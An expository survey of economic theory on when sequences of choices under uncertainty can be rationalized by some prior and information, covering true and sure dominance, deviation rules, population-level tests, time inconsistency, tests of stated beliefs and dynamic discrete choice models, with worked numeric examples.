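| | stay out | invest, then pull back | invest twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| good state | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| bad state | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Suppose she invests in the first round and then pulls back. She would have been better off staying out, whichever state held, so a critic might call this incompetent. Her sequence is apparently dominated, meaning another sequence, or a lottery over sequences, gives a higher payoff in every state.

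But news can explain what she did. Suppose early reports have convinced her that the good state is 75 per cent likely, and she expects to learn the truth between the rounds. She plans to go on in the good state and pull back in the bad one, so her expected payoff from investing is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−1) = 1.25. Staying out would give her 0, so she invests. If she then learns that the state is bad, she pulls back, because that leaves her with −1 and going on would leave her with −2. She would pull back even without being certain, as long as she thought the good state less than 25 per cent likely.

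This explanation works only if some news arrives between the rounds. If she had learned everything before the first round, she would either have stayed out or invested twice. Similarly, if packing takes any effort, the explanation works for the walker who packed an umbrella and then unpacked it only if some news arrived in between.

A sequence that is not apparently dominated can always be rationalized. If we treat each whole sequence as a single action, the Wald-Pearce lemma implies that some belief makes such a sequence at least as good as any other. An agent who starts with that belief and expects to learn nothing new could choose it. The analyst therefore needs to examine only apparently dominated sequences, and some of those, like the chief executive's, can be rationalized too.

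### Advice that she could have followed

To refute a sequence of choices, the analyst must find a better alternative that the agent could have followed whatever she knew at the time. A chief executive who invests and then pulls back would have earned 1 more in both states by staying out. But she could not have followed a rule of staying out only when she would otherwise invest and then pull back, because she decides whether to invest before she knows whether she will pull back.

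De Oliveira and Lamba therefore use deviation rules like Rehbeck's, but theirs replace whole intended sequences of actions. Such a rule must be adapted, which means that what the decision maker does up to any date depends only on what she intended to do up to that date. Let D(c|b) be the probability that she takes sequence c when she intended b. For every date t, if two intended sequences share their first t actions, D must give each possible sequence of first t actions the same probability under both.

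An adapted version of the obvious advice is to stay out whenever she was going to invest at all. If she would have invested twice in the good state, following it gives her 0 instead of 2.

No other rule does better. Suppose that, when she was going to invest, a rule makes her stay out with probability r. If she was going to invest twice and the state is good, she gets at most 2(1 − r), so the rule makes her worse off unless r is 0. If r is 0, she always makes the first investment. If she then decides to pull back, the rule can only change that by making her go on, which loses her another 1 in the bad state.

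A sequence a is truly dominated if some deviation rule D meets two conditions, where u(D(b), ω) is her expected utility from following the rule when she intended b and the state is ω:

- u(D(a), ω) > u(a, ω) in every state ω.
- u(D(b), ω) ≥ u(b, ω) for every sequence b and every state ω.

The second condition is necessary because, when she changes an early step, she may be starting a different sequence. De Oliveira and Lamba prove that some prior and information can rationalize a sequence if and only if it is not truly dominated. The chief executive's sequence is apparently dominated but not truly dominated, so the analyst cannot conclude that she is irrational.

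### Waiting before a bet

The theorem does rule out some behaviour. Suppose a firm can bet on one of two technologies, X or Y, and the state is which one will succeed. A correct bet pays 5 and a wrong one pays 3. The firm can also wait and bet in the next period, but waiting multiplies its payoff by δ, a number between 0 and 1. Immediate bets are denoted x and y, and bets after waiting are denoted wx and wy.

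| | x | y | wx | wy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X succeeds | 5 | 3 | 5δ | 3δ |
| Y succeeds | 3 | 5 | 3δ | 5δ |

The analyst sees the firm wait and then bet on X. Waiting can bring in at most 5δ, and an immediate bet brings in at least 3, so no information could justify waiting if δ is below 3/5.

Allowing the firm to randomize gives a stronger result. If it tosses a fair coin to choose between x and y, its expected payoff is 4 in either state. This is more than 5δ if δ is below 4/5, so waiting is irrational for these values too. If δ is 4/5 or more, waiting can be rationalized. A firm that thinks the two technologies equally likely to succeed, and expects to learn which one will before the second period, gets 5δ by waiting and 4 by betting at once.

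The deviation rule behind this result replaces wx and wy with the even lottery and leaves immediate bets unchanged. De Oliveira and Lamba write that the rule sends x to y, but this must be a slip, because under that rule a firm that bet correctly on X would get 3 instead of 5, which violates the second condition.

A rule that replaces wx with x and wy with y isn't adapted, because the firm may not know which bet it will choose until the second period. If the firm could follow it, the rule would be an improvement for every δ below 1, since the firm would make the same bets sooner.

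An analyst who doesn't know δ can also use the result to bound it. If the firm is rational and waits, δ must be at least 4/5, whatever information the firm had.

Options that the firm turned down can tighten this bound. In a 2019 version of their paper, de Oliveira and Lamba add a second project, which pays 6 for a correct bet and nothing for a wrong one. A firm that waits must choose which of the two projects to keep open. If it keeps the first, it cannot expect to learn the truth, because a firm that expected to learn the truth would keep the second and earn 6δ instead of 5δ.

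The deviation rule now mixes two changes, which apply when the firm was going to wait with the first project. With probability 2/3, the firm bets at once, choosing its bet by a coin toss. With probability 1/3, it waits with the second project and then makes the bet it would have made with the first. If that later bet would have been right, the firm gets 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 6δ instead of 5δ. If it would have been wrong, the firm gets 2/3 × 4 instead of 3δ. The gain is 8/3 − 3δ in both cases, which is positive if δ is below 8/9.

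If δ is at least 8/9, the choice makes sense for a firm that expects news that is right three times in four. Waiting with the first project is then worth δ(0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 3) = 4.5δ, which is at least 4. Waiting with the second is also worth 0.75 × 6δ = 4.5δ.

### When later news can guide the deviation

In the waiting example, an immediate bet ends the problem, so the firm can't use later news. In other cases, a good deviation rule must let the decision maker use it. The payoffs in one of de Oliveira and Lamba's abstract examples fit a choice between two shops. Someone goes to a shop, hears a forecast there, and then buys an umbrella or a sun hat. Both shops sell the same goods, but the second also gives every customer a voucher worth 1.

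| | rain | dry |
|---|---|---|
| first shop, umbrella | 3 | 0 |
| first shop, sun hat | 0 | 3 |
| second shop, umbrella | 4 | 1 |
| second shop, sun hat | 1 | 4 |

She goes to the first shop and buys an umbrella. These choices cannot be rational, because going to the second shop and buying whatever she would have bought in the first would raise her payoff by 1 in every case. This alternative rule is adapted, because she still chooses the shop before hearing the forecast and chooses what to buy afterwards.

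Ignoring the forecast would not work. If she always bought an umbrella in the second shop, she would get 1 on a dry day when she would otherwise have bought a hat worth 3. If she went there and tossed a coin between the two goods, she would expect 2.5, which is also less than 3.

Testing a sequence of choices can rule out more than testing each choice separately only if the payoff from one choice depends on choices at other dates. Suppose a decision maker's total payoff is the sum of a separate payoff for each date. Since her actions don't affect what she learns, she can do no better than to choose the best action at each date. If each of her actions is optimal under some belief that rules out no state, signals can move her from one of these beliefs to the next, so her sequence can be rationalized. This helps explain why Shmaya and Yariv found that any behaviour can fit Bayesian updating.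 Their subjects report the most likely state each time, and no report affects the payoff from another.

### Why one rule is enough

Half of the theorem is easy to prove. Suppose a deviation rule D dominates the sequence a, and take any plan that sometimes leads to a. Because D is adapted, the agent could apply it to each step of her plan as she goes along. She would never do worse, and she would do better whenever the plan led to a. So the plan was not optimal, whatever her prior and information.

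The other half is harder. If a cannot be rationalized, then for every prior and information structure that lead her to a, she has a better plan, but the plan could be different each time. De Oliveira and Lamba show in four steps that a single rule gives her a better plan in every case.

1. They replace signals with recommendations, as in the test of a single decision, except that the adviser recommends an action at each date. Her alternative plans can then respond only to recommended actions, so they are exactly the deviation rules.
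2. They combine the prior and the information into one set of numbers. Let γ(b, ω) be the probability that the state is ω and the adviser recommends the sequence b. Her expected gain from a deviation rule D is the sum of γ(b, ω)[u(D(b), ω) − u(b, ω)] over all sequences and states. This is linear in γ and also in the probabilities that make up D. Since the analyst doesn't know her prior, γ can be any distribution that gives a positive probability.
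3. They reverse the order. For every such γ there is a rule with a positive gain, and a switching lemma turns this into one rule that has a positive gain for every such γ.
4. They apply this rule to extreme cases. If γ puts all its weight on a and one state, the gain is positive only if the rule improves on a in that state. If γ puts nearly all its weight on another sequence b in one state, and a little on a, the rule must do at least as well as b there, since any loss would outweigh the small gain. So the rule meets both conditions for true dominance.

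The minimax theorem behind the Wald-Pearce lemma cannot prove the third step. As the probability of *a* shrinks towards zero, the agent's best possible gain can shrink towards zero too. The least favourable case then has a value of 0, and exchanging the minimum and maximum gives 0 again, which doesn't show that any single rule always gains.

The switching lemma avoids the problem because only finitely many linear conditions are involved. Suppose X is a set defined by finitely many linear inequalities, strict or weak, and Y is the set of all weighted averages of a finite list of points. Let f(x, y) be linear in each variable, apart from constants. If for every x in X some y in Y makes f(x, y) positive, then a single y in Y makes f(x, y) positive for every x in X. Here X is the set of distributions γ that give a positive probability, Y is the set of deviation rules, and the finite list contains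 the rules that don't randomize.

The proof uses a 1936 theorem by Theodore Motzkin. When a finite list of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply them by suitable numbers and add them to get a contradiction. These numbers also give the lottery the analyst needs.

The waiting example with δ = 0.7 shows how this works. Let g₁ and g₂ be the probabilities that the adviser recommends wx when X succeeds and when Y does, and let g₃ and g₄ be the same probabilities for wy. If the firm's behaviour were optimal, it could not gain by betting on X whenever it was going to wait, or by betting on Y whenever it was going to wait:

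1.5g₁ + 0.9g₂ + 2.9g₃ − 0.5g₄ ≤ 0

−0.5g₁ + 2.9g₂ + 0.9g₃ + 1.5g₄ ≤ 0

Adding the two inequalities gives g₁ + 3.8g₂ + 3.8g₃ + g₄ ≤ 0. This is impossible, because none of these probabilities is negative and the firm sometimes waits. The inequalities have equal weight in the sum, so the firm should have given the two bets equal probability.

### Finding the rule

An analyst doesn't have to guess the deviation rule. The conditions on D are all linear, so a computer can search for it with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the probabilities D(c|b) and a number k, which is the gain that the rule guarantees when the agent intended the observed sequence a. The program makes k as large as possible, subject to four conditions:

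- For each intended sequence b, the probabilities D(c|b) are not negative and add up to 1.
- D is adapted.
- For every b and ω, the sum over c of D(c|b)[u(c, ω) − u(b, ω)] is at least 0.
- For every ω, the sum over c of D(c|a)[u(c, ω) − u(a, ω)] is at least k.

The sequence is truly dominated exactly when the largest possible k is positive. With δ = 0.7, the program for wx gives k = 1. The rule that achieves it replaces waiting with a bet on X with probability 3/4 and a bet on Y otherwise. It favours X because the analyst saw the firm bet on X. It can't favour X more, because a firm that would have waited and then bet correctly on Y already only breaks even. At δ = 0.8 the largest k is 0, so waiting can be rationalized.

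The program grows quickly with the number of dates. With two actions at each of ten dates, there are 1,024 sequences, and D contains more than a million probabilities.

De Oliveira and Lamba showed in the 2019 version that the analyst does not need to check most rules. If a sequence is dominated, then for some date there is a rule that replaces every sequence with the same choices up to that date with one that begins differently, and leaves all other sequences unchanged. In the investment example, there are 27 ways of assigning a replacement to each of the three sequences. Only 15 of them are adapted, and only two of those could rule out investing and pulling back. One has the agent stay out whenever she was going to invest, and the other has her go on whenever she was going to pull back. Each makes her worse off in some case, so investing and pulling back cannot be ruled out.

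The number of rules to consider can fall much further in stopping problems, in which the agent decides at each date whether to stop or continue. De Oliveira and Lamba report from a companion paper that, with T dates, the analyst needs to consider only T rules, even though the number of possible rules can grow exponentially with T.

The analyst can also use a single lottery over rules to dominate every truly dominated sequence, instead of a separate rule for each. The lottery gives some probability to a dominating rule for each of these sequences. It never lowers a payoff, because none of the rules does, and it raises the payoff of each truly dominated sequence in every state.

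### Why checking one step at a time can fail

Backward induction gives an even simpler but only partial test. If the agent's later actions are truly dominated in the problem she faced after her earlier ones, then her whole sequence is truly dominated. But a sequence can be truly dominated even though each step makes sense separately.

In another of de Oliveira and Lamba's examples, the payoffs fit someone who buys an umbrella from one of two shops and can return it before the weather arrives. The second shop gives better refunds, and its umbrella also works as a parasol.

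| | rain | dry |
|---|---|---|
| first shop, keep | 3 | 0 |
| first shop, return | 1 | 1 |
| second shop, keep | 3 | 1 |
| second shop, return | 2 | 2 |

She buys from the first shop and returns the umbrella. Buying there makes sense if she is certain of rain, because both umbrellas are then worth 3. Returning it makes sense if she thinks the chance of rain is at most one in three. But a Bayesian who is certain of rain can never come to doubt it, so no information explains both steps. The deviation rule is to buy from the second shop and keep or return the umbrella as she would have done with the first. This raises her payoff by 1, whether or not it rains, if she would have returned the umbrella, and never lowers her payoff if she would have kept it.

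This example also shows that true dominance differs from codominance, which Roger Myerson introduced in 1986 for games with several stages in which a mediator advises the players. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, describe codominated actions as those that no reasonable belief could motivate. A reasonable belief must fit what the player knows and assume that her opponents will avoid codominated actions in future. De Oliveira and Lamba's agent fits into this framework if nature is an extra player who chooses the state and doesn't care about the outcome.

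Neither of the shopper's actions is codominated, because each is optimal under some belief. Myerson's method checks actions one stage at a time, so it does not detect that the two beliefs are incompatible. It never rules out a sequence that can be rationalized, but it can fail to rule out one that cannot.

The example depends on a tie. Suppose the second shop's umbrella leaks slightly and is worth 2.9 in rain. If the shopper thinks rain is 95 per cent likely and expects to learn the weather in time to return her purchase, buying from the first shop is worth 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 1 = 2.9 and buying from the second is worth 0.95 × 2.9 + 0.05 × 2 = 2.855. She therefore buys from the first shop and returns the umbrella if she learns that the day will be dry, so her sequence can now be rationalized. De Oliveira and Lamba think it reasonable to conjecture that Myerson's method would remove every truly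 dominated sequence if no two sequences had the same payoff in the same state. They add that many applications have such ties.

Replacing signals with recommendations is also simpler with one agent. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that this step holds in single-agent games, but show that it can fail when several players interact over time and must behave rationally even after unexpected moves.

### Risk aversion makes waiting easier to explain

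In a single decision, greater risk aversion can add to the set of actions that are optimal under some belief, but it never removes any. De Oliveira and Lamba prove the same for the sequences of actions that an analyst can rationalize.

Suppose the numbers in the waiting example are amounts of money and the firm's owner dislikes risk. The even lottery over 5 and 3 is now worth less to her than a sure 4. If her utility is the square root of the amount, the lottery is worth as much as a sure 3.94, so waiting can be rationalized whenever 5δ is at least 3.94, which means δ is at least about 0.79. If her utility is the logarithm of the amount, the minimum δ falls to about 0.77. As her risk aversion increases, the minimum approaches 3/5.

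It never falls below 3/5, because a sure bet dominates waiting there and the rule needs no lottery. If a rule without lotteries dominates a sequence, the analyst only needs to know how the agent ranks the payoffs to rule the sequence out, whatever the agent's attitude to risk.

The general proof follows the proof for a single decision but replaces lotteries over actions with deviation rules. If a rule dominates a sequence for the more risk-averse agent, it also dominates that sequence for the less risk-averse one. De Oliveira and Lamba don't know of a proof that works directly with information. Information that explains a sequence for one agent may not explain it for another, because agents with different attitudes to risk can have different best plans.

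### When actions bring information

The theorem assumes that the agent would have received the same news whatever she did. This is often false, since people may learn about a job by taking it or about a drug by prescribing it. Makris and Renou (2021), in *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games*, let the news depend on her past actions as well as on the state.

The change can reverse the result in the voucher example, where going to the first shop could not be rationalized. Suppose the first shop displays the forecast and the second does not. If the shopper thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, she expects 3 from the first shop, because she will buy the right thing, and only 2.5 from the second. Going to the first shop is therefore strictly better. The old deviation rule fails because it requires her to buy in the second shop what she would have bought in the first, and without the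 forecast she cannot know what that is.

Makris and Renou's example has two periods, in each of which the agent can guess left, guess right or pass. A correct guess gives a payoff of 1, and a wrong guess or a pass gives 0. She passes and then guesses left. Under de Oliveira and Lamba's assumption, this sequence is truly dominated, because guessing by coin toss in the first period, without changing her second action, would have raised her expected payoff by 1/2 in either state.

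But suppose passing reveals the answer and guessing reveals nothing. If she thinks the two answers equally likely, passing earns her 0 in the first period and 1 in the second, while two uninformed guesses earn her 1/2 each on average. The totals are equal, so passing first is as good as guessing. With a third period, passing first would be strictly better, since it would earn her 2 instead of an average of 1.5.

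Makris and Renou replace true dominance with a stricter condition, sure dominance. The agent still compares obeying an adviser with following another plan, but once she disobeys, the adviser may change the later recommendations and make them useless to her. A sequence is surely dominated if some plan does better than it in every state, and no worse than any other sequence, whatever the adviser recommends after she first disobeys. A sequence can be rationalized in this wider sense exactly when it is not surely dominated. Every surely dominated sequence is truly dominated, but passing and then guessing left is truly dominated and not surely dominated.

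In the published version, *Information design in multistage games* (2023), Makris and Renou define sure dominance with full plans of recommendations, so that the adviser's later advice can depend on what the agent has done. If her actions cannot affect the advice, sure dominance reduces to true dominance.

The waiting example does not change. A firm that bets at once has no decisions left, so only the news it learns by waiting matters. Waiting is still worth at most 5δ and an even lottery is still worth 4, so the bound on δ remains 4/5. Any other problem in which the agent only decides when to stop is also unaffected, because she needs information only while she continues.

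## 2019 to 2026: what populations of sequences can refute

Bad news between the two rounds can explain why one chief executive invested and then pulled back, but not why every chief executive in a large group did so, if each had separate news. Nobody would invest knowing that she was bound to pull back, so each must have seen a fair chance of continuing, and some should have continued.

De Oliveira and Lamba prove two further theorems about many agents who face the same decision with the same payoffs. Each agent gets news independent of everyone else's. The analyst doesn't see the news but knows what share of the agents took each sequence of actions. One theorem also assumes that the analyst knows which state each agent faced.

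### What a deviation rule must improve

With the states on record, the analyst can work out exactly how much a deviation rule D would have gained or lost the group. Let γ(a, ω) be the share of agents who took sequence a in state ω. Some prior and information can explain the record unless an adapted rule makes

Σ γ(a, ω) [u(D(a), ω) − u(a, ω)] > 0,

where the sum runs over all sequences and states. This extends Caplin and Martin's test of a single decision to sequences. The analyst can ignore rules that toss coins, because the gain from a lottery over rules is an average of the gains from the rules in it, and at least one of those does as well as the lottery.

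Without the states, the analyst knows only the share γ(a) of agents who took each sequence, and any state might lie behind each choice. The test therefore uses the state in which the rule does worst for each sequence, and then averages over the sequences:

Σ γ(a) min_ω [u(D(a), ω) − u(a, ω)] > 0.

The record can be rationalized unless some adapted rule satisfies this inequality, and here the rule may need to randomize. The table compares the two tests with the test for a single sequence.

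| the analyst records | gains and losses across sequences | gains and losses across states |
|---|---|---|
| one sequence | no loss on any, and a gain on the observed one | worst case |
| the share taking each sequence | average | worst case for each sequence |
| the share taking each sequence in each state | average | average |

With data on a population of sequences, a rule that loses a little on one sequence can be evidence against the agents' rationality if it gains enough on another. Such a rule can't be used this way in the test of a single sequence, because the observed sequence might have been very unlikely.

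### At most two thirds can pull back

In the investment example, staying out pays 0, pulling back pays −1, and investing twice pays 2 in the good state and −2 in the bad one. Suppose the analyst tries the rule "always stay out" without a record of the states. The rule gains 1 for each firm that pulled back. For each firm that invested twice, it could gain 2 or lose 2, so the analyst must count a loss of 2.

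If g is the share of firms that pulled back and h the share that invested twice, the rule guarantees a gain of g − 2h. When this is positive, no information can explain the data. An explanation therefore requires g to be at most 2h, so at most two thirds of all firms can pull back.

Some information leads to exactly that share. Suppose 120 firms each have a project, 60 of the projects are good, and nobody learns anything before the first round. Between rounds, 40 of the firms with good projects hear that their projects are good. The other 80, of which 20 have good projects, hear bad news.

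- After bad news, the chance of a good project is 20 in 80. Going on is worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 2 = −1, the same as pulling back, so pulling back is optimal.
- Before the first round, a firm expects 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. That averages 0, the same as staying out, so investing is optimal.

So 80 firms in 120 pull back, and all of them are rational.

De Oliveira and Lamba apply the same method to a manager who wants an employee to work for two rounds. Suppose finishing the task adds 30 to the employee's utility and each round of work subtracts 20. An easy task takes one round and a hard one takes two. Working twice always leaves him with −10, which is worse than not starting, yet up to half of such employees can rationally do it. Suppose that 40 tasks in 60 are easy, and that after the first round the manager tells 30 of the employees with easy tasks that they have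 finished. The other 30 hear nothing. One in three of them has an easy task, so stopping gives them 10/3 − 40/3 = −10 on average, the same as working a second round.

Data that also record the states can refute more than choices alone. Suppose 60 of the 120 firms pulled back and 60 invested twice. These choices alone pass the test. But if 30 of the firms that pulled back had good projects, going on would have earned those 60 firms an average of 0 instead of −1. No information the firms might have had can explain why they all pulled back, because pulling back makes sense only when the chance of a good project is at most one in four.

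Knowing only the frequency of each state also helps. If 90 per cent of projects are good, at most about 13 per cent of firms can pull back, because at least three quarters of the firms that pull back must have bad projects.

### Estimating impatience

In the waiting example, a correct bet pays 5, a wrong one pays 3, and waiting multiplies either payoff by δ. Waiting can be rational only if δ is at least 4/5, and for any such δ every firm can rationally wait. But the firms cannot all rationally wait and then choose X, because they would have done better to bet on X at once.

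When δ = 0.9, a firm could follow the rule "instead of waiting, bet on X with probability 0.95 and on Y otherwise". A firm that would have waited and then chosen X gains 0.4 whichever technology succeeds. A firm that would have waited and then chosen Y loses 1.4 in the worst case, when Y succeeds. The rule therefore guarantees a gain if more than 1.4/1.8, or 7/9, of the firms that wait go on to choose X. For general δ, the rule is to bet on X with probability (1 + δ)/2, which implies that the share of waiting firms that choose X is at most 3 − 2/δ.

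Suppose δ is 0.9 and the two technologies are equally likely to succeed. The firms then reach this limit if each waits for a report biased towards X. A firm receives the report "X" whenever X will succeed, and also in five of every nine cases in which Y will. Out of 18 firms, 14 then choose X, and 13 bet correctly. The average payoff is 0.9 × (13 × 5 + 5 × 3)/18 = 4, the same as the expected payoff from betting at once.

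The analyst can also reverse the argument to find a lower bound on δ. If a share s of all firms wait and then choose X, δ must be at least 2/(3 − s). A share of 90 per cent implies that δ is at least 0.95. If the share is half or less, the bound is 4/5, the same as the analyst could infer from one firm.

The firms that wait and choose Y also help bound δ. Suppose that out of 100 firms, 60 wait and choose X, 5 wait and choose Y, and 35 bet at once. Then 60 of the 65 firms that wait choose X, so δ must be at least 0.96. If firms differ in impatience, the bound still applies to the most patient of them.

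The method works for any unknown feature of preferences. For each deviation rule, the analyst discards the values of that feature at which the rule would dominate the data. After applying every rule, the analyst is left with exactly the values at which some prior and information can explain the data. Applying even one rule gives a valid bound. Econometricians have used similar reasoning for single decisions, for example to estimate how much bidders value goods at auctions.

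### Why the news must be independent

Suppose the firms are all in the same industry, so that a boom or a slump would affect all their projects. Every firm invests after an encouraging public forecast, then pulls back after a gloomy one. They are all rational, although 100 per cent of them pulled back rather than two thirds. De Oliveira and Lamba point out that when firms can receive the same news like this, the analyst can conclude only that none of the observed sequences is truly dominated.

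The firms can have different sources of information. If each group's information explains that group's choices, then the groups' information taken together explains all their choices.

The group test requires the firms to be right about how often each kind of news arrives. Suppose each firm thinks its project has a 75 per cent chance of being good and expects to learn the truth between the rounds, but in fact every project is bad. All the firms invest, and then all of them pull back. Each firm chose well given its beliefs, but the group fails the test. The test of a single sequence only requires that the agent thought her news was possible.

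### When people change their minds

These bounds depend on known payoffs, but in many experiments on self-control the analyst sees only which option people prefer. In a well-known experiment that Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen published in 1998, about half the subjects picked a healthy snack when choosing a week ahead. When they could revise the choice a week later, only about 20 per cent picked a healthy one. Many economists have read such reversals as evidence that people's preferences are inconsistent over time, and in particular that immediate pleasures tempt them.

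Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show how little such data can prove. They assume the analyst knows how an agent ranks the options in advance and how often she has each ranking later. In between, she may learn something that affects her tastes, such as how hungry she is. She is time-consistent if the value she gives each option in advance is the average of the values she may give it later.

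An earlier version of the paper explains the snack data in this way. Suppose that when the time comes, a subject has an 80 per cent chance of preferring the unhealthy snack by 1 unit of utility. She has a 20 per cent chance of having overeaten, in which case she prefers the healthy one by 5. On average the healthy snack is better by 0.2, so if she doesn't know how she will feel, she chooses it in advance. If 38 per cent of subjects don't know and the rest do, the share choosing the healthy snack in advance is 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2, or 50 per cent. A week later only the 20 per cent who have overeaten want it. About 30 per cent of subjects switch to the unhealthy snack, and nobody switches the other way. (The paper gives the figure as 38 per cent, but a fifth of those who didn't know still want the healthy snack.)

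With two options, choices refute time consistency only if the agent prefers one option in advance and always prefers the other when the time comes. If she chooses a healthy snack in advance and sticks to it even one time in a hundred, her choices could still be consistent, because she may want it more than 99 times as strongly on that occasion as she wants the unhealthy one on each of the others.

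Strack and Taubinsky prove that the same holds for options along a line, such as how much of a job to do today rather than tomorrow. They assume that each later preference has a single best point and that options get worse on either side of it. Suppose someone plans to do half the job on the first day. An analyst can refute time consistency only if, when the day comes, that person always wants to do less than half or always wants to do more. Strack and Taubinsky know of no study that has found such a pattern.

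When the options have no natural order, as with several different meals, the condition involves lotteries. The data refute time consistency exactly when one lottery is better than another according to the advance ranking but worse according to every later ranking, however strong the person's preferences are.

Estimates of present bias have the same problem. Economists often measure it by the factor β in quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Suppose someone plans to do half of a job on the first day but does 45 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Suppose also that her cost of effort rises with the square of effort. Strack and Taubinsky list seven assumptions about what she learns and when, each of which fits these data exactly. The usual assumption gives a β of 0.82, but the others give values from 0.56 to 1.53, and a value above 1 would mean bias towards the future.

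The analyst could rule all this out by assuming that only temptation changes between the two dates. Then someone who gives in on one occasion should give in to the same degree on the next. An experiment on food choice measured the same people twice and found correlations of 0.2 to 0.33. Stable differences between people can therefore explain only about 4 to 11 per cent of the variation in how they revised their choices.

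### Putting a price on the change

Experimenters can avoid the problem by "pricing out" the options, which means measuring how much money an agent would give up to get the one she prefers. Suppose that in advance she would pay $1 to get the healthy snack over the unhealthy one. Later, she would pay $1 to get the unhealthy snack 80 per cent of the time and $5 to get the healthy one 20 per cent of the time. On average, the healthy snack is then worth only 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = $0.20 more to her. If she were time-consistent, the average would still be $1.

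This works because money measures how strongly she feels at both dates. The analyst must assume that the value of a dollar to her doesn't depend on how hungry she is. This assumption is reasonable for small sums paid well after the snack, but not for large ones, because she might also learn something about her finances between the two dates.

Some experiments use the same method to measure present bias. They ask people how much money, paid later, they would want for extra work. If β is 0.8, someone should ask on average for 25 per cent more for work due today than for work due next week.

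Even then, a failure need not be due to temptation. Strack and Taubinsky's definition of time consistency also requires the agent to know how often each state occurs. If she underestimates how often she will be tired, she will ask for too little in advance and may look biased towards the present.

### Testing stated beliefs

An analyst who can ask people for their probabilities doesn't need to know their payoffs. Augenblick and Rabin's test tracks the probability p that a person gives to an event. They call the sum of the squared changes in p "movement" and p(1 − p) "uncertainty". For a Bayesian, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so the test works even if the person never learns whether the event happened.

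The proof takes one line for a single change. If her belief goes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

A Bayesian expects q to equal p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero, and so does its sum over any number of changes.

The right-hand side of the formula is positive when a belief moves back towards one half, so people whose beliefs tend to drift back to the middle fail the test by moving too much. The test detects nothing when p is one half, because 2p − 1 is then zero. Someone who always went from 50 to 75 per cent would not be Bayesian, but those changes would pass the test.

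When the analyst averages over real events, the prior must match how often the events happen. Suppose people give a 20 per cent chance to events that happen 40 per cent of the time, and then learn the outcome. Their movement is 0.64 when the event happens and 0.04 when it doesn't, an average of 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.28. Their uncertainty falls by only 0.16, so they seem to move 75 per cent too much, even though they updated correctly. If the events happened 10 per cent of the time, they would seem to move too little.

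Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three sets of data.

- More than 3,000 people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their beliefs moved 20 per cent more than their uncertainty fell. Those who moved a lot on one event also tended to do so on others, which suggests a stable trait.
- An algorithm that estimates a baseball team's chance of winning as the game goes on moved slightly less than its uncertainty fell.
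- In a large betting market on sports, the two were close to equal once Augenblick and Rabin had removed very rapid price changes that looked like trading noise.

The forecasters may have overreacted to news or underweighted what they already knew, since both biases lead to too much movement. The same result would appear if some of them had started with the wrong odds.

The test works because a probability can only lie between 0 and 1. If people instead report their best estimate of a quantity, such as next year's inflation, any sequence of estimates, however erratic, could come from a Bayesian who thinks the quantity might be extremely high or low. To test these reports, the analyst would also need to know how uncertain people were at each point.

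### Models that supply the beliefs

Most empirical work on sequences of choices makes much stronger assumptions about beliefs to estimate preferences more precisely. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that take this approach. Economists estimate dynamic discrete choice models mainly to predict the effects of new policies. Machine learning researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from human behaviour, then train a system such as a robot or a self-driving car to maximise it.

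Both fields usually describe the agent in the same way. For example, the manager of a bus garage sees each month how worn an engine is and decides whether to replace it. Her decision affects both her reward now and the engine's condition next month. Managers facing equally worn engines don't all make the same choice, so the analyst assumes that rewards include random shocks that only the manager sees. The analyst wants to recover her rewards, her patience and her beliefs about how engines wear out.

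Economists including John Rust (1994) and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) showed that choices alone can't reveal all the unknown numbers in the model. Suppose there are ten possible levels of wear and two actions. The record gives ten probabilities of replacement, one for each level, but the model has about 200 unknown numbers.

Even an analyst who knows a manager's beliefs and patience cannot recover her rewards from her choices. Suppose her monthly discount factor is 0.9, and the owner pays her a bonus of 9 whenever she replaces an engine and charges her 10 when the new engine is in place the next month. A charge of 10 next month is worth 9 today, so the two cancel out. She makes the same decisions as she would without them, and the analyst can't tell whether the payments exist.

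The scheme would matter if conditions changed. Suppose half of all replacements start to fail, leaving the old engine in place. She would still get the bonus for every attempt but would incur the charge only half the time, so she would replace engines more often. Two models that explain her past behaviour equally well would then make different predictions.

Economists usually solve the problem with three assumptions:

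- Her beliefs match how engines actually wear out (rational expectations).
- The analyst knows her discount factor.
- For each level of wear, the analyst knows the reward from one of the actions.

These assumptions and a specific distribution for the shocks let the analyst calculate all the other rewards. If the last assumption is wrong, the model still fits past choices perfectly, but its predictions may be wrong. The analyst can also recover her rewards, up to a constant, by observing her choices under two sufficiently different patterns of wear.

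In other cases the analyst knows the rewards and estimates the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players that assumes a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. The study uses players' serve directions to infer how they think each direction affects their chances of winning, which also requires assumptions about the form of those beliefs. De Oliveira and Lamba leave information unrestricted, so they get a range for δ, whereas a dynamic discrete choice model would normally give a single estimate.

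The uncertainty about rewards matters less when the aim is to predict behaviour in familiar conditions. Google researchers inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips on Google Maps and used them to recommend routes, which improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

### Choices from many menus

Another way to study changing tastes is to leave them unrestricted and collect much more data. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, let agents' utilities change in any way from one period to the next. They assume the analyst knows how often agents choose each option from each menu after each history of earlier choices.

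Tastes tend to persist, so people's earlier choices can help predict their later ones, but the model limits how. Suppose 60 per cent of shoppers buy brand x when the only alternative is y, and 60 per cent still buy x when a shop also offers z. Under the model, the same people must buy x in both cases, so their choices next week must follow the same pattern too. If merely having seen z changes what they buy later, the model is wrong. Testing this requires data both from shops that sell z and from shops that don't.

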